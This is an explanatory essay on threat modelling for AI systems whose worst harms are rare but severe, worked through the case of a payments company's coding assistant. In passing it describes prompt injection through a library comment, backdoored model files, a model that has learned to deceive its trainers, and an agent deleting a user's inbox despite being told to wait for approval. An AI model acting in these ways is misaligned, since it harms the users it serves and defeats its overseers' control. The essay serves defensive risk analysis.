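# Threat modelling for AI systems when harms are unlikely but severe

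## What a threat model is, and why rare severe harms are hard for it

A threat model is a written account of what people want to protect in a system, what could go wrong, the steps that would lead to it, and what they will do about it. The practice comes from software security, where teams use it to find weaknesses early, because a design is easier to change than finished code. A threat model can be a page of notes or a formal document with diagrams. Companies and public bodies now apply the practice to artificial intelligence, where some of the most severe harms are very unlikely and unintended.

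The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short statement by fifteen security and privacy practitioners, organises the work around four questions. A small online shop is enough to show how they apply.

The shop's developers start with "What are we working on?" They draw a diagram of the customer's browser, the web server, the database of orders and the outside firm that processes card payments. They mark every place where data arrives from someone the shop does not control. Security engineers call such a place a trust boundary. Next they ask "What can go wrong?" A customer could change the order number in the web address and read a stranger's name and home address. A criminal could try a long list of stolen passwords. A flood of requests could take the shop offline on its busiest day.

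The next question is "What are we going to do about it?" The server can check that each order belongs to the account requesting it. The shop can delete old addresses, leave card numbers to the payment firm, and accept an hour's outage. The last question is "Did we do a good enough job?" A tester changes an order number on the finished site and confirms that the server refuses the request.

In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Adam Shostack (2024) traces the wording of the four questions to work between 2006 and 2014 and defends it in detail. People ask what they will do about a problem, rather than how they will fix it, because they can mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer a risk. They ask what can go wrong, rather than what the threats are, because the plainer phrase lets more people answer and avoids arguments about terminology. This second choice matters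 a good deal for AI, where much of what can go wrong involves no attacker.

### The basic terms

Suppose a payments company with 200 developers adopts a coding assistant. The vendor built the assistant on an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and operates it on servers in the payments company's country. Many companies are in a similar position.

A hazard is a source of possible harm, whether or not anyone intends it, such as a tendency in the assistant to round currency amounts wrongly. A threat is a possible harm that comes from someone acting against the system or its users, such as an outsider tricking the assistant into revealing a password. Usage varies. NIST's *threat* collects definitions from the American standards agency's own publications, and most of them cover any circumstance or event that could do damage, intended or not. The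 narrower sense is more useful here because it separates attacks from accidents.

A safeguard is anything that makes a step towards the harm less likely or its result less severe. Examples include code review and a cap on the payments that new code can send without human approval. The cap works even when the review has failed.

Severity is how bad the outcome is if it happens. *MIL-STD-882E* (Rodriguez, 2012), the American military's safety standard, has four severity levels. "Catastrophic" covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible environmental damage or a loss above $10 million, and "negligible" covers financial losses below $100,000. Likelihood is the probability of the outcome over a stated period and amount of use. The figure is close to meaningless without the amount of use. If each developer sends the assistant fifty requests each working day, and one request in a million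 produces a dangerous fault, a single developer would encounter a fault about once every eighty years on average. The company as a whole sends 10,000 requests a day, so it would encounter one every hundred working days on average.

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* describes risk as typically a function of severity and likelihood, and the military standard describes it in much the same way.

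### STRIDE, and the harms it was not built to find

Security teams often use a checklist called STRIDE to work out what can go wrong. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) described it for Microsoft's product teams to use while designing a product. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering with data, repudiation (acting and then being able to deny it), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers the system never granted). *Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006) matches each threat to the security property it violates. For instance, spoofing violates authentication, and denial of service violates availability. The method is to divide a system into parts and check each part against the threats that apply to it.

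STRIDE was built to find design flaws that let someone read, change, block or control what they should not. It does this well, and each of the shop's three problems fits under one of its letters. But in 1999 Kohnfelder and Garg also listed problems outside the six categories. One was "trust abuse", in which software from a trusted source violates the user's privacy, on purpose or by accident. Their example was code that sends a user's profile back to the vendor without asking. A buyer of an AI service has reason to worry about the same abuse by its supplier.

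Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, explains the gap in general terms by distinguishing security from safety. Security protects a system from its surroundings by guarding the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, usually against an adversary. Safety protects people, property and the natural environment from the system. A team that lists threats looks for someone who might act against the system, so it lists nothing when no such person exists, however much damage the system does.

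Harm can also occur without a malfunction. Khlaaf contrasts two requirements for a self-driving car. The ordinary requirement is that the car shall move into the correct lane for an approaching turn. The safety requirement is that the car shall not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement and still cause a crash. Similarly, a coding assistant can deliver what a developer asked for, in code that runs, and still leave thousands of customers with the wrong fee.

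Khlaaf concludes that threat modelling in the security sense is the wrong tool for measuring the harms an AI system poses, and that it belongs inside a wider safety assessment, with threats as one type of hazard. The criticism is right about checklists of attacks, but it applies less to the practice as a whole, which was never strictly limited to attacks. Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system's resources, and they classed data corruption by faulty code as tampering. The term has also widened in research on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that "threat model" there corresponds roughly to what safety standards call a hazardous event. Shostack's four questions can cover hazards without being changed, but the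 list of things people look for when answering the second question has to change.

Some writers divide the field by intent instead. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintentional failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security. The two divisions usually agree, but they differ when a court orders the vendor to hand over the payments company's stored code. A division by intent has no obvious place for this loss, because nobody has attacked anything and nothing has failed. Khlaaf's version handles it better because it starts from who bears the harm. Neither division separates the causes cleanly. As *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) points out, a security event can become a safety accident, and a safety mechanism can give attackers a new way in. For example, an attacker could use an emergency switch, installed as a safeguard, to halt all payments.

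### What AI changes

In February 2026 Microsoft published guidance that names three features of AI systems which upset the usual way of working.

A language model can produce different results from the same input, and the range of possible inputs is too large for anyone to list. One good answer to a test question is therefore weak evidence about the next thousand answers. A developer checking a conventional program can often follow one path through the code and say what will happen, but a team checking a language model has to consider a range of possible behaviour, including behaviour that is rare and severely harmful.

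Models also tend to follow instructions, because their developers optimise them to be helpful and compliant. Conventional software treats outside text as data, but a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in a single stream, so a sentence in a document can work as a command. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that the model will read. At the payments company, an attacker could hide them in a comment in a software library that a developer downloaded from the internet.

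An assistant with tools and memory also has more reach, because it can run other programs, carry information from one session to the next and start further tasks without a person at each step. If it has permission to change files, its mistakes can take effect without anybody acting on them, unlike a wrong sentence in a chat window. These features also make one another worse. For example, an instruction hidden in a library may work only sometimes, which makes it hard to catch in testing, and when it does work, the assistant uses its tools to carry it out.

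None of this requires malice, and Microsoft includes accidental misuse in the same exercise, such as when users mistake a probable answer for an expert judgement or assume that somebody else has put safeguards in place. A companion page, Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, lists overreliance and persuasive but wrong answers as a fourth challenge alongside the other three. Microsoft's emphasis has shifted since its earlier guidance, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), which was largely a catalogue of attacks, such as poisoning a model's training data. But one of that document's review questions was how a team would know about wrong outputs that caused no error report, which is still among the hardest questions a buyer can put to a vendor.

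### Who does the work

Model developers, vendors, buyers and regulators all do some of it, and each sees a different part of the system.

The developers of the most capable models write safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards that follow from the results. The law increasingly requires this. The European Union's AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and California makes large developers publish their frameworks. Singhal (2026) describes both laws in *The Conscience Fallacy* and objects that the frameworks mostly measure a model against thresholds its own developer chose. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international standard on safety, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where society's current values determine what is tolerable. Testing the model alone cannot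 establish whether its risk is tolerable, since the risk also depends on who deploys the model and for what.

Vendors threat-model the products they sell, as Microsoft's teams did with STRIDE. Buyers can take part too, and NIST wrote its guide for procurement and contracting officers as well as for engineers and auditors. Regulators and legislators do a coarser version when they decide which events a company must report. For example, California's law treats a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test, as a critical safety incident if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

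In the payments company's case, the model's developer may not know that the company exists, because anyone can download an open-weight model. The vendor knows how the assistant works but not what the company's code does with money. The company knows what a wrong fee would cost it but knows little about what went into the model's training. Only the company can combine this information for its own use of the tool, and it will have to ask for some of it.

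### Two difficulties

A worry such as "we do not trust this model" may be reasonable, but it is too vague to test or guard against, because it contains no specific prediction and no step that a safeguard could interrupt. A more specific version is that the assistant leaves out a permission check, the reviewer misses the omission, and a customer sees another customer's payments. The company can then measure how often the assistant omits such checks, plant a few omissions to see how many its reviewers catch, and restrict what a customer's account can reach. It might also find that the worry was unfounded.

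A chain of steps like this, from a hazard or threat to a loss that someone bears, is a mechanism of harm. Engineers map such mechanisms with diagrams such as fault trees and event trees. Long lists of AI harms do not describe these mechanisms. Khlaaf argues that published catalogues do not show how a harm applies to a given system, what would follow from it or how probable it is.

The other difficulty, which remains even when the mechanism is clear, is that an event that has never happened has no frequency to count. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a circuit will fail because parts of that type have failed before, at random and at measured rates. Khlaaf explains that software failures are systematic: they come from flaws in the design that cause failure when the right conditions arise, not from wear. Machine learning makes the likelihood of failure even harder to estimate, because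 a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. In 2023 Khlaaf regarded the likelihood of such failures as an open problem, and her method does not estimate it.

A clean record is therefore hard to interpret. It may mean that the system is harmless, that the conditions for the harm have not yet come up, or that the harm has happened and nobody noticed. If an attacker can choose to trigger a failure, even years of trouble-free use are almost no evidence that it won't happen. Hernan and colleagues warn that an attacker will deliberately bring about a flaw that has a one in a billion chance of appearing at random.

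People who lack a numerical probability tend to pick a word instead, and their choice can change the risk rating. In the risk matrix that Rodriguez presents, a catastrophic outcome that is "improbable" rates as a medium risk, the same as a negligible loss that happens frequently. The catastrophic outcome becomes a serious risk if it is called "remote" and a high risk if it is called "occasional", and a more senior official has to accept a high risk. When a harm has no track record, two competent assessors could defend different words and have no evidence to settle the disagreement. Microsoft advises setting priorities by severity because, it says, multiplying a high impact by a low likelihood often creates false comfort.

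## Deciding what the threat model covers

Before a team lists any harms, it has to settle several questions whose answers depend on the details of the tool. The payments company's 200 developers make about 1,000 changes a year to security-sensitive code, which handles log-ins, permissions or the movement of money. The vendor runs the assistant on domestic servers. The assistant can read the company's whole source code repository and propose changes, but a developer has to approve each change before it takes effect. The worst outcome is a loss of 50 million dollars.

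### Forms of supply

The table lists four common ways of getting an AI tool. One is an agent, which acts on files and accounts as well as answering questions. An agent can come in any of the other three forms, so its row applies in addition to the row for that form.

| Form of supply | Who can see the data | Who can change the behaviour | Who would notice a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The vendor and its subcontractors | The vendor, at any time | The vendor; customers only if the change is obvious or they test for it |
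| Model on one's own servers | One's own staff, unless other software sends data out | One's own staff; before the download, the model's developer or anyone who altered the file | One's own staff, for changes made after the download |
| Feature inside another product | The product's maker and its AI supplier | Both of them | Perhaps nobody, if the customer does not know which model the product uses |
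| Agent with access to files and accounts | The model's supplier and any service the agent contacts | The supplier, and anyone whose text the agent reads | Whoever sees the effects, often after the action |

A customer of a hosted service can learn little from the model's name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a provider can change the model's parameters, standing instructions, filters, serving software and hardware while keeping the same name. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable. Users noticed because the change affected the tone of ordinary conversations, and OpenAI reversed the update within four days. An assistant that began to skip one permission check in fifty would show no such change in tone.

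Ristea and Mavroudis also tested whether customers could rely on an identifier that OpenAI attached to each answer to mark the configuration that produced it. Over two months, they collected 69,600 identifiers by sending the same prompt with the same settings to six model names. The most stable was a dated version, which customers would expect to stay fixed, but it still returned 37 different identifiers, and the most common appeared in under a fifth of its answers. A customer therefore cannot use the identifier to confirm that today's system is the one they tested. The result does not show that the answers got worse, because OpenAI does not publish exactly what the identifier means.

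An open-weight model adds another uncertainty when somebody else hosts it, because the host can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a statistical test for this. When a host replaced one answer in ten, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged honest hosts no more than 7% of the time. *KBF* (2026) reports detecting all 155 substitutions with no false alarms in 16 controls, but its method needs an official copy of the model for comparison. If the payments company's vendor has adapted the open-weight model, there is no public copy of the adapted version, so the company would have to ask for a copy.

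Running the model oneself removes most of these doubts, but not those about its origin. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can show whether the file has changed since its publisher released it. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from the cyber agencies of eight countries, notes that such checks on a dataset cannot reveal changes made before publication. The same is true of a model file, so a backdoor, which is behaviour deliberately added to appear only under chosen conditions, would go undetected if it was there before the file was published.

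A threat model for an agent should focus on what the agent can reach. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agent safety, describes how a Meta security researcher's agent began deleting her inbox, with no attacker involved, although she had told it to wait for approval. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), the security firm NCC Group recommends treating a language model as a potential attacker and denying it anything an attacker should not have. The payments company partly follows this advice, because the assistant cannot change code without approval. But the assistant can read everything in the repository, including any passwords developers have left there.

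The company cannot inspect the vendor's servers or the model's training. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) recommends writing down and justifying each security assumption about a component that cannot be inspected. The company might write that the vendor deletes code after 30 days, citing the contract as evidence, and that the model contains no backdoor, noting that it has almost no evidence for this. Recording the backdoor assumption is better than declaring the training out of scope, which would remove a possible cause of the worst outcome from the document.

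### What to protect, and from whom

Microsoft advises teams to start with what they are protecting rather than with attacks, and warns that teams often under-protect abstract things such as trust and correctness. The payments company would probably list its source code, customer records and passwords without prompting. It should also list the correctness of the code the assistant proposes, because an error there can lose the company money even if nothing leaks.

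The threat model should also cover the ability to keep working without the supplier. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to stop foreign nationals using two of its models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who was sending one of them a test message every minute or so, lost access at 9:59 that evening. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported its return on 1 July. It came back slightly different. RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026) reported that an older model would now handle some routine coding and debugging.

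Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout the 19 days, so customers that could switch to them lost some quality but kept the service, which was lost only where tools worked solely with the disabled models. Some companies may not have known whether they could switch. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that such controls can affect models embedded in internal tools and automated agents.

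The threat model should also cover harm to people outside the contract. A shopper whose payment goes astray has no agreement with the vendor and may never have heard of the payments company. If the team counts only the company's own losses, it may see a fault that takes five dollars from each of 100,000 people as a modest refund bill.

The next step is to list who could cause harm. The vendor can read the code and change the assistant. The joint guidance recommends also identifying the model's developer, the data centre operator and the vendor's other subcontractors, and remembering that ownership can change. In its guidance for company boards, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) asks whether they can see the security of third- and fourth-party suppliers, and whether they understand who owns, controls or influences their vendors from abroad. Most countries cannot avoid the question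 of foreign control by buying at home. According to iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says*, nearly all the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States, and China is the only other country with several competitive ones.

The team should ask what each government could compel, and from whom. The payments company's own government could order the vendor to hand over stored code. If the vendor has a foreign parent company, the parent's government might try to do the same, wherever the servers are. A government with power over the model's developer could have influenced the training before release, and domestic servers give no protection against that. It cannot, however, use the developer to read the payments company's code or switch off a copy that the vendor has already downloaded.

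The list should also include outsiders, such as criminals who plant instructions in public software, and the company's own staff. A developer might approve a change without reading it, or use the assistant to disguise a theft. The last entry should cover harms that can occur without a hostile actor.

Google's *Risks* lists AI risks and assigns each one to "model creators", who train models, to "model consumers", who build products with them, or to both. The list could help a team divide the work, but its categories fit the running case poorly. It assigns the excessive collection and sharing of user data to creators alone, but the creator of an open-weight model never sees the payments company's code, and the vendor does. The vendor would count as the consumer, which leaves no category for the payments company, although that company decides what the assistant can read and who approves the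 changes. A team using such a list should replace the categories with the names of real organisations.

### Period, amount of use and the alternative

A year is a convenient period because contracts and budgets are annual. But a flaw that enters the code this year may cause a loss three years later. The payments company should count the flaws introduced during the year, whenever the loss occurs. Otherwise, the assistant will seem safer than it is when it is new, because its flaws will have had little time to cause losses.

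Different harms also need different measures of use. For a flaw in payment code, the measure is the 1,000 security-sensitive changes, not the far larger number of requests developers send. For a service interruption, it is the number of days the company relies on the vendor. For disclosure, it is how much code the vendor holds and for how long.

Then the team has to choose what to compare the tool with. Extra risk is the risk with the tool minus the risk under a named alternative. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies this idea to evaluating bids for public contracts, subtracting the risk when two people do the work from the risk when a person and an AI do it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating the risk without AI, using historical rates where they exist. The payments company has years of records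 of faults in code that people wrote without AI.

Suppose those records show that, without an assistant, 10 missing permission checks get past review in every 1,000 changes. With the assistant the figure is 14, and with a rival vendor's assistant it would be 13. (These figures are invented.) The assistant adds four missing checks compared with no tool, but only one compared with the rival, which makes it look nearly harmless. The company can use the first comparison to decide whether to use an assistant at all, and the second to decide which one to buy.

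When a customer compares two vendors, the risks common to both may largely cancel out. Examples are the risk of disclosure if both store the customer's code, and the risk of a backdoor if both built on the same open-weight model. Both risks count in full when the customer compares a vendor's tool with using no tool.

The subtraction can also hide harms that the AI caused. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) separates outcomes that would have happened anyway from those that the AI changed, such as a cancer that a doctor misses with an AI's help but would have found without it. In the example, the assistant might have prevented four of the ten original omissions and caused eight new ones. The net increase would still be four, but the new omissions may be in places where reviewers are not used to looking. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing the difference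 in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. "Four more per 1,000 changes" is therefore more useful than "40% more".

AI developers face the same choice, and some have made it in a way that should concern buyers. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. This comparison is relevant because a company's extra precautions may achieve little if an equally capable model is available without them. However, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* explains that each new model can look only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk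 Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparison with other models as one measure but opposes relying on it alone.

A buyer could drift in the same way by comparing each year's tool with the one it replaces. The payments company can prevent this by keeping its record from before it had any assistant as a fixed baseline. That record will become less realistic with time, especially if developers without an approved assistant would use one at home. So the company should record how the tool compares with both having no tool and the best available rival. It should also estimate the total risk of any outcome it could not survive because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains, total risk can rise undetected when the baseline keeps moving.

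### Outcomes the organisation could not recover from

The team should list the severe events it wants to cover before anyone estimates their probability. Otherwise it may leave out an event because someone has already called it improbable. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) describes how the Idaho National Laboratory does this for power grids and other essential services. The team agrees on a threshold of harm and on the systems it will examine, then combines them into one sentence. The paper's example is an outage tied to the company's transmission lines or connected systems that costs more than one million dollars to repair.

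The method simply assumes that an attacker already has access, knowledge and resources, which postpones the argument about whether an attack is likely. For an accident, the payments company can assume that a dangerous change has already passed review, and ask what would happen next. Its list might read:

- Money leaves through a flaw in payment code, and the total cost reaches 50 million dollars.
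- The company cannot process payments for more than three days.
- The company can no longer establish from its records and backups how much each customer is owed.
- Customers' payment histories become public.

People who know the company's finances and operations have to set the thresholds, because a larger firm might survive a loss that would close a smaller one. They also need to agree on which losses count towards the 50 million dollars. Freeman and colleagues leave legal payments out of their measure of cost, but the payments company should include compensation and fines, because it would have to pay those too. The third entry reflects another criterion from Freeman and colleagues, which is whether an organisation could trust its systems again after restoring them.

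The laboratory's teams look for ideas in human error, engineering failures and natural disasters, then remove any event that nobody could cause by digital means. The payments company can remove any event that the assistant could not contribute to, such as a flood at its offices. The company should not remove an event just because it cannot yet see how the assistant would cause it.

Microsoft also recommends deciding early what a system must never do. For the payments company, the assistant must never hold credentials for the live payment system or approve its own changes.

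## Writing down how a harm would happen

The payments company has listed the outcomes it could not recover from, but not how they would come about. Next, it needs to write out each mechanism of harm as a chain of steps, in enough detail that somebody could test or interrupt a step.

### A form for one mechanism

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a well-formed scenario should name: the hazard or threat that starts it, the conditions that must already hold, the later events in causal order, the points where existing barriers could hold or fail, and the final harm. A company buying an AI tool has reason to add three items. The first is the access an attacker needs, because the company can often restrict that access even when it can do nothing about the attacker. The second is who bears the loss, since this may be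 a shopper who isn't party to any contract. The third is what would be visible before the final harm, so that the company has a chance to stop the chain of events partway.

The table fills in such a form for the first outcome on the company's list.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | The assistant sometimes leaves out permission checks |
| Actor, if any | None for the flaw; a criminal to exploit it |
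| Access needed | An ordinary customer account |
| Triggering event | A developer asks for new refund code, and the assistant proposes code that does not check who made the original payment |
| Step 1, and the safeguard that must fail | The change goes live; code review must miss the omission |
| Step 2, and the safeguard that must fail | A criminal claims refunds on other people's payments; the company's tests of the live site must miss the flaw |
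| Step 3, and the safeguards that must fail | The refunds continue until the total cost reaches 50 million dollars; the cap on automatic payments and the daily comparison of accounts must both fail |
| Loss | 50 million dollars, including compensation and fines |
| Who bears it | The company; if it closes, the shops and shoppers it owes money |
| What would be visible | Similar omissions that reviewers catch in other changes; refunds to accounts that never made a purchase; complaints |

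This chain starts as an accident and continues as an attack, so a company that kept separate lists for safety and security might put half of it on each list and never see the whole chain.

The last row is especially useful for rare harms. The company has never lost 50 million dollars, so it has no record of the final step, but it may have dozens of records of the first step.

Two tests help to separate a good entry from a vague one. The first is whether the team can name an observation that would make the mechanism less likely. This is easy for the refund chain. The company could plant forty omissions in changes awaiting review and find that its reviewers catch all of them, or send a large test refund and find that the cap stops it. An entry for a backdoor in the model barely passes. Whoever put the backdoor there would have designed it to stay hidden in tests, so clean results make it only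 slightly less likely. If nobody can think of such an observation, the team has probably written down a general worry, and should either break it into steps or drop it.

The second test is to name the step that a proposed safeguard would prevent or make less likely. A course on responsible AI for all 200 developers would make step 1 less likely if it taught reviewers to look for missing permission checks, but it might not affect the chain at all if it covered only general principles. The vendor's domestic servers also fail this test, because the flawed refund code would do the same damage wherever the model ran. They may still be worth paying for, but a different entry would have to justify them.

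A vendor may instead offer a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a given use. Touzet and colleagues do not accept it as a substitute. People writing a safety case look for evidence to support a claim of safety, so they have less reason to work through every way the system could cause harm. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has objected that a persuasive case can hide failures nobody examined, and that safety cases would be more useful if their writers tried to show that the system was unsafe. The payments company could still use a vendor's safety case as evidence about particular steps, such as whether the vendor deletes stored code on time.

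### Drawing the chain

The form works well for a single chain. A drawing is easier to check when many chains lead to the same loss, or when one event could lead to several losses.

A fault tree starts from a bad outcome and works back to the combinations of failures that would cause it. Engineers join the failures with AND gates, which require every failure to occur, and OR gates, which require at least one. Here is a small fault tree for the refund case, in words.

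**Outcome: refund fraud costs the company 50 million dollars.** All four of the following must occur (AND):

- A change without a permission check reaches review. Any one of these is enough (OR):
  - The assistant omits the check by mistake.
  - Instructions hidden in a software library make the assistant omit it.
  - A backdoor in the model makes the assistant omit it.
- The reviewer approves the change.
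- A criminal finds the flaw before the company does.
- The cap on automatic payments does not stop the refunds. Either of these is enough (OR):
  - The new code pays refunds by a route that the cap does not cover.
  - Each refund is below the cap, and nobody compares the daily totals.

Engineers use the term "minimal cut sets" for the smallest combinations of failures that produce the outcome. This tree has six, because any of the three causes can combine with either failure of the cap. The reviewer's approval is in all six, so better review makes all of them less likely, while protection against hidden instructions affects only two. If the company extended the cap to every payment route and applied it to daily totals as well as single refunds, none of the six would remain. But a fault tree contains only the failures its authors thought of, and this one leaves out the possibility that somebody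 raises the cap.

An event tree runs the other way, from one event to its possible outcomes. Suppose the flawed refund code is already live. The company may find the flaw first and lose nothing. If a criminal finds it first, the cap may stop the refunds early. If it doesn't, the finance team may notice the same evening, or only after several weeks. Losses across these four outcomes range from nothing to 50 million dollars. An event tree suits a team that knows what the starting event would be, such as a sudden loss of the vendor's service, and wants to know how far the damage could go.

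Touzet and colleagues explain that analysts typically use the two trees together, with an event tree for the sequence after the first event and fault trees to find out how each safety system along the way could fail. A bow-tie diagram puts both on one page. Its left side shows the causes of a central event and the barriers that prevent it, and its right side shows the consequences and the barriers that limit the damage.

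In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team takes the parts of the system one at a time and writes in a table how each could fail, why, and what would follow. In one row, they might write that a developer changes a setting, which makes the payment cap read amounts in the wrong currency and let large refunds through. A longer version, FMECA, ranks the rows by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to deceive the people training it. They rate the severity as catastrophic, the likelihood as low but not zero, and detection as extremely unlikely, so the failure ranks high despite its low likelihood. FMEA suits systems with well-defined parts, but it can miss a loss that needs several failures at once because it takes the parts separately.

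It can also miss a loss in which no part fails, which is where systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is most useful. An STPA analyst describes the system as a set of control loops, in each of which a controller gives commands and receives feedback about their effects. The analyst then looks for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances. At the payments company, the reviewer is a controller, the approval is a command, and the test results are the feedback. Suppose no test covers a refund from the wrong account. The assistant writes the code the developer asked for, the tests pass, and the reviewer therefore approves the change. Everyone has followed the procedure, but the flaw goes live. Adding a test for the wrong account would improve the reviewer's feedback. Touzet and colleagues think the method suits complex systems that combine people and technology, and an approval process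 around an AI agent is such a system.

A Bayesian network represents events as points, with an arrow wherever one event changes the probability of another. It is most useful when safeguards share a weakness. If the assistant writes both the refund code and its tests, one misunderstanding of the permission rules can produce the flaw, cause the tests to miss it and give the reviewer false confidence. Engineers use the term "common cause" for a single fact that makes several safeguards fail together. A fault tree that shows testing and review as separate failures can hide a common cause, whereas a network would have arrows from the misunderstanding to both. Touzet and colleagues recommend such networks partly because other people can inspect the assumptions, but they warn that the arrangement of arrows is a strong assumption and hard to validate. A team can learn a lot by debating the arrows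 before assigning any probabilities.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general problem with borrowing these methods. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network this way. A model may also fail in ways that nobody has diagrammed. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

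The objection is stronger against a developer's analysis of its own model than against a buyer's. In the tree above, the model is one branch, and the others are reviewers, caps and accounts, which the company can inspect and test. That would change if the assistant could approve its own changes or send payments, because then a failure missing from the tree could bypass the other branches.

### Searching in both directions

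Diagrams organise the mechanisms that a team has already thought of. To help teams find others, Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which the aerospace industry took up during the Apollo programme and nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core. In their version for AI, assessors work through a system's "aspects", which include its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do). For each aspect, they look for nearby hazards and trace how these could lead to harm in society. They record their evidence and assumptions, choose broad bands for likelihood and severity rather than precise figures, and enter the results in a workbook that produces a summary report card.

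Threat modelling involves searching forward from the system's features to possible harms, and backward from harms to their causes. Touzet and colleagues liken the forward search to an event tree and the backward search to a fault tree.

The payments company can do both in an afternoon. Working forwards, it might start from the assistant's access to any passwords left in the repository. The assistant could copy a password into a suggestion, or send it to the vendor along with the surrounding code. Someone who obtained the vendor's stored data could then use the password to log in to a database. Each step is ordinary, but together they could lead to the publication of customers' payment histories, one of the harms on the company's list.

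Working backwards, it might start from another entry on that list: it can no longer establish how much each customer is owed. This requires both the current records and the backups to be wrong. The backups would be wrong if the error had begun before the oldest of them. So the team should look for errors small enough to go unnoticed for a long time, such as the assistant's tendency to round currency amounts wrongly. If the team had searched forward from that tendency, it could easily have stopped at "a customer loses a cent".

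The forward search would have missed accumulation, which Wisakanto and colleagues call a "propagation operator", meaning a process that makes a harm larger or changes it as it spreads. Another propagation operator is correlation. If 200 developers use one assistant, the same rounding error can appear in dozens of places. The framework also separates hazards of competence from hazards of incompetence. The rounding error is a hazard of incompetence, because the assistant fails at something the company wants it to do. An assistant that is very good at finding weaknesses in payment code is a hazard of competence, because a dishonest employee could use the same skill. Teams that think of AI risk only as error tend to leave out hazards of competence.

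The framework is aimed at general-purpose AI and at harm to society as a whole, and most buyers would not need all of it. The two-way search is the part most worth borrowing.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers a simpler format. Each risk begins as one line with a hazard, an event and a consequence, such as a model with offensive cyber skills, an attack, and damage to critical infrastructure. Chin then expands the line into a flowchart and marks where people could intervene. Upstream measures act on the hazard, for example by limiting what a biological design tool can do. Downstream measures limit the damage after something has gone wrong, for example by making a pandemic less likely or less severe.

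Placing the measures on the diagram shows who could take them. In one of Chin's cases, AI gradually displaces human workers until people lose much of their autonomy. The hazard is that AI is good at many tasks, and most people want it to be, so most of the measures have to come downstream. The payments company is in a similar position on a smaller scale, because it wants its assistant to be able to write payment code. The vendor can reduce the model's tendency to omit checks, but nearly all the measures the company itself can take, such as review and the payment cap, are downstream.

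Some of Chin's cases also have no threat actor, which is why Chin prefers the phrase "risk pathway" to "threat model". Environmental damage from data centres has no triggering event either, because the harm builds up continuously. The same could be true of the rounding error, and the company could then write "none, builds up over time" in that row of the form. Chin acknowledges that each diagram covers only one scenario for its risk and gives no probabilities. The diagrams illustrate how to write down a mechanism and should not serve as a complete list of mechanisms.

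### A public example: Chinese models in American companies

Writing down how a harm would happen can help a public argument, such as the one over whether Chinese AI models are a security risk. In April 2026 two US House committees, the Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China, wrote to the rental platform Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They added the delivery company DoorDash to their investigation in July. On 20 November the two chairmen, both Republicans, published a joint report. According to its foreword, from the Homeland Security Committee, the investigation drew on company documents, written responses and briefings, some of them classified.

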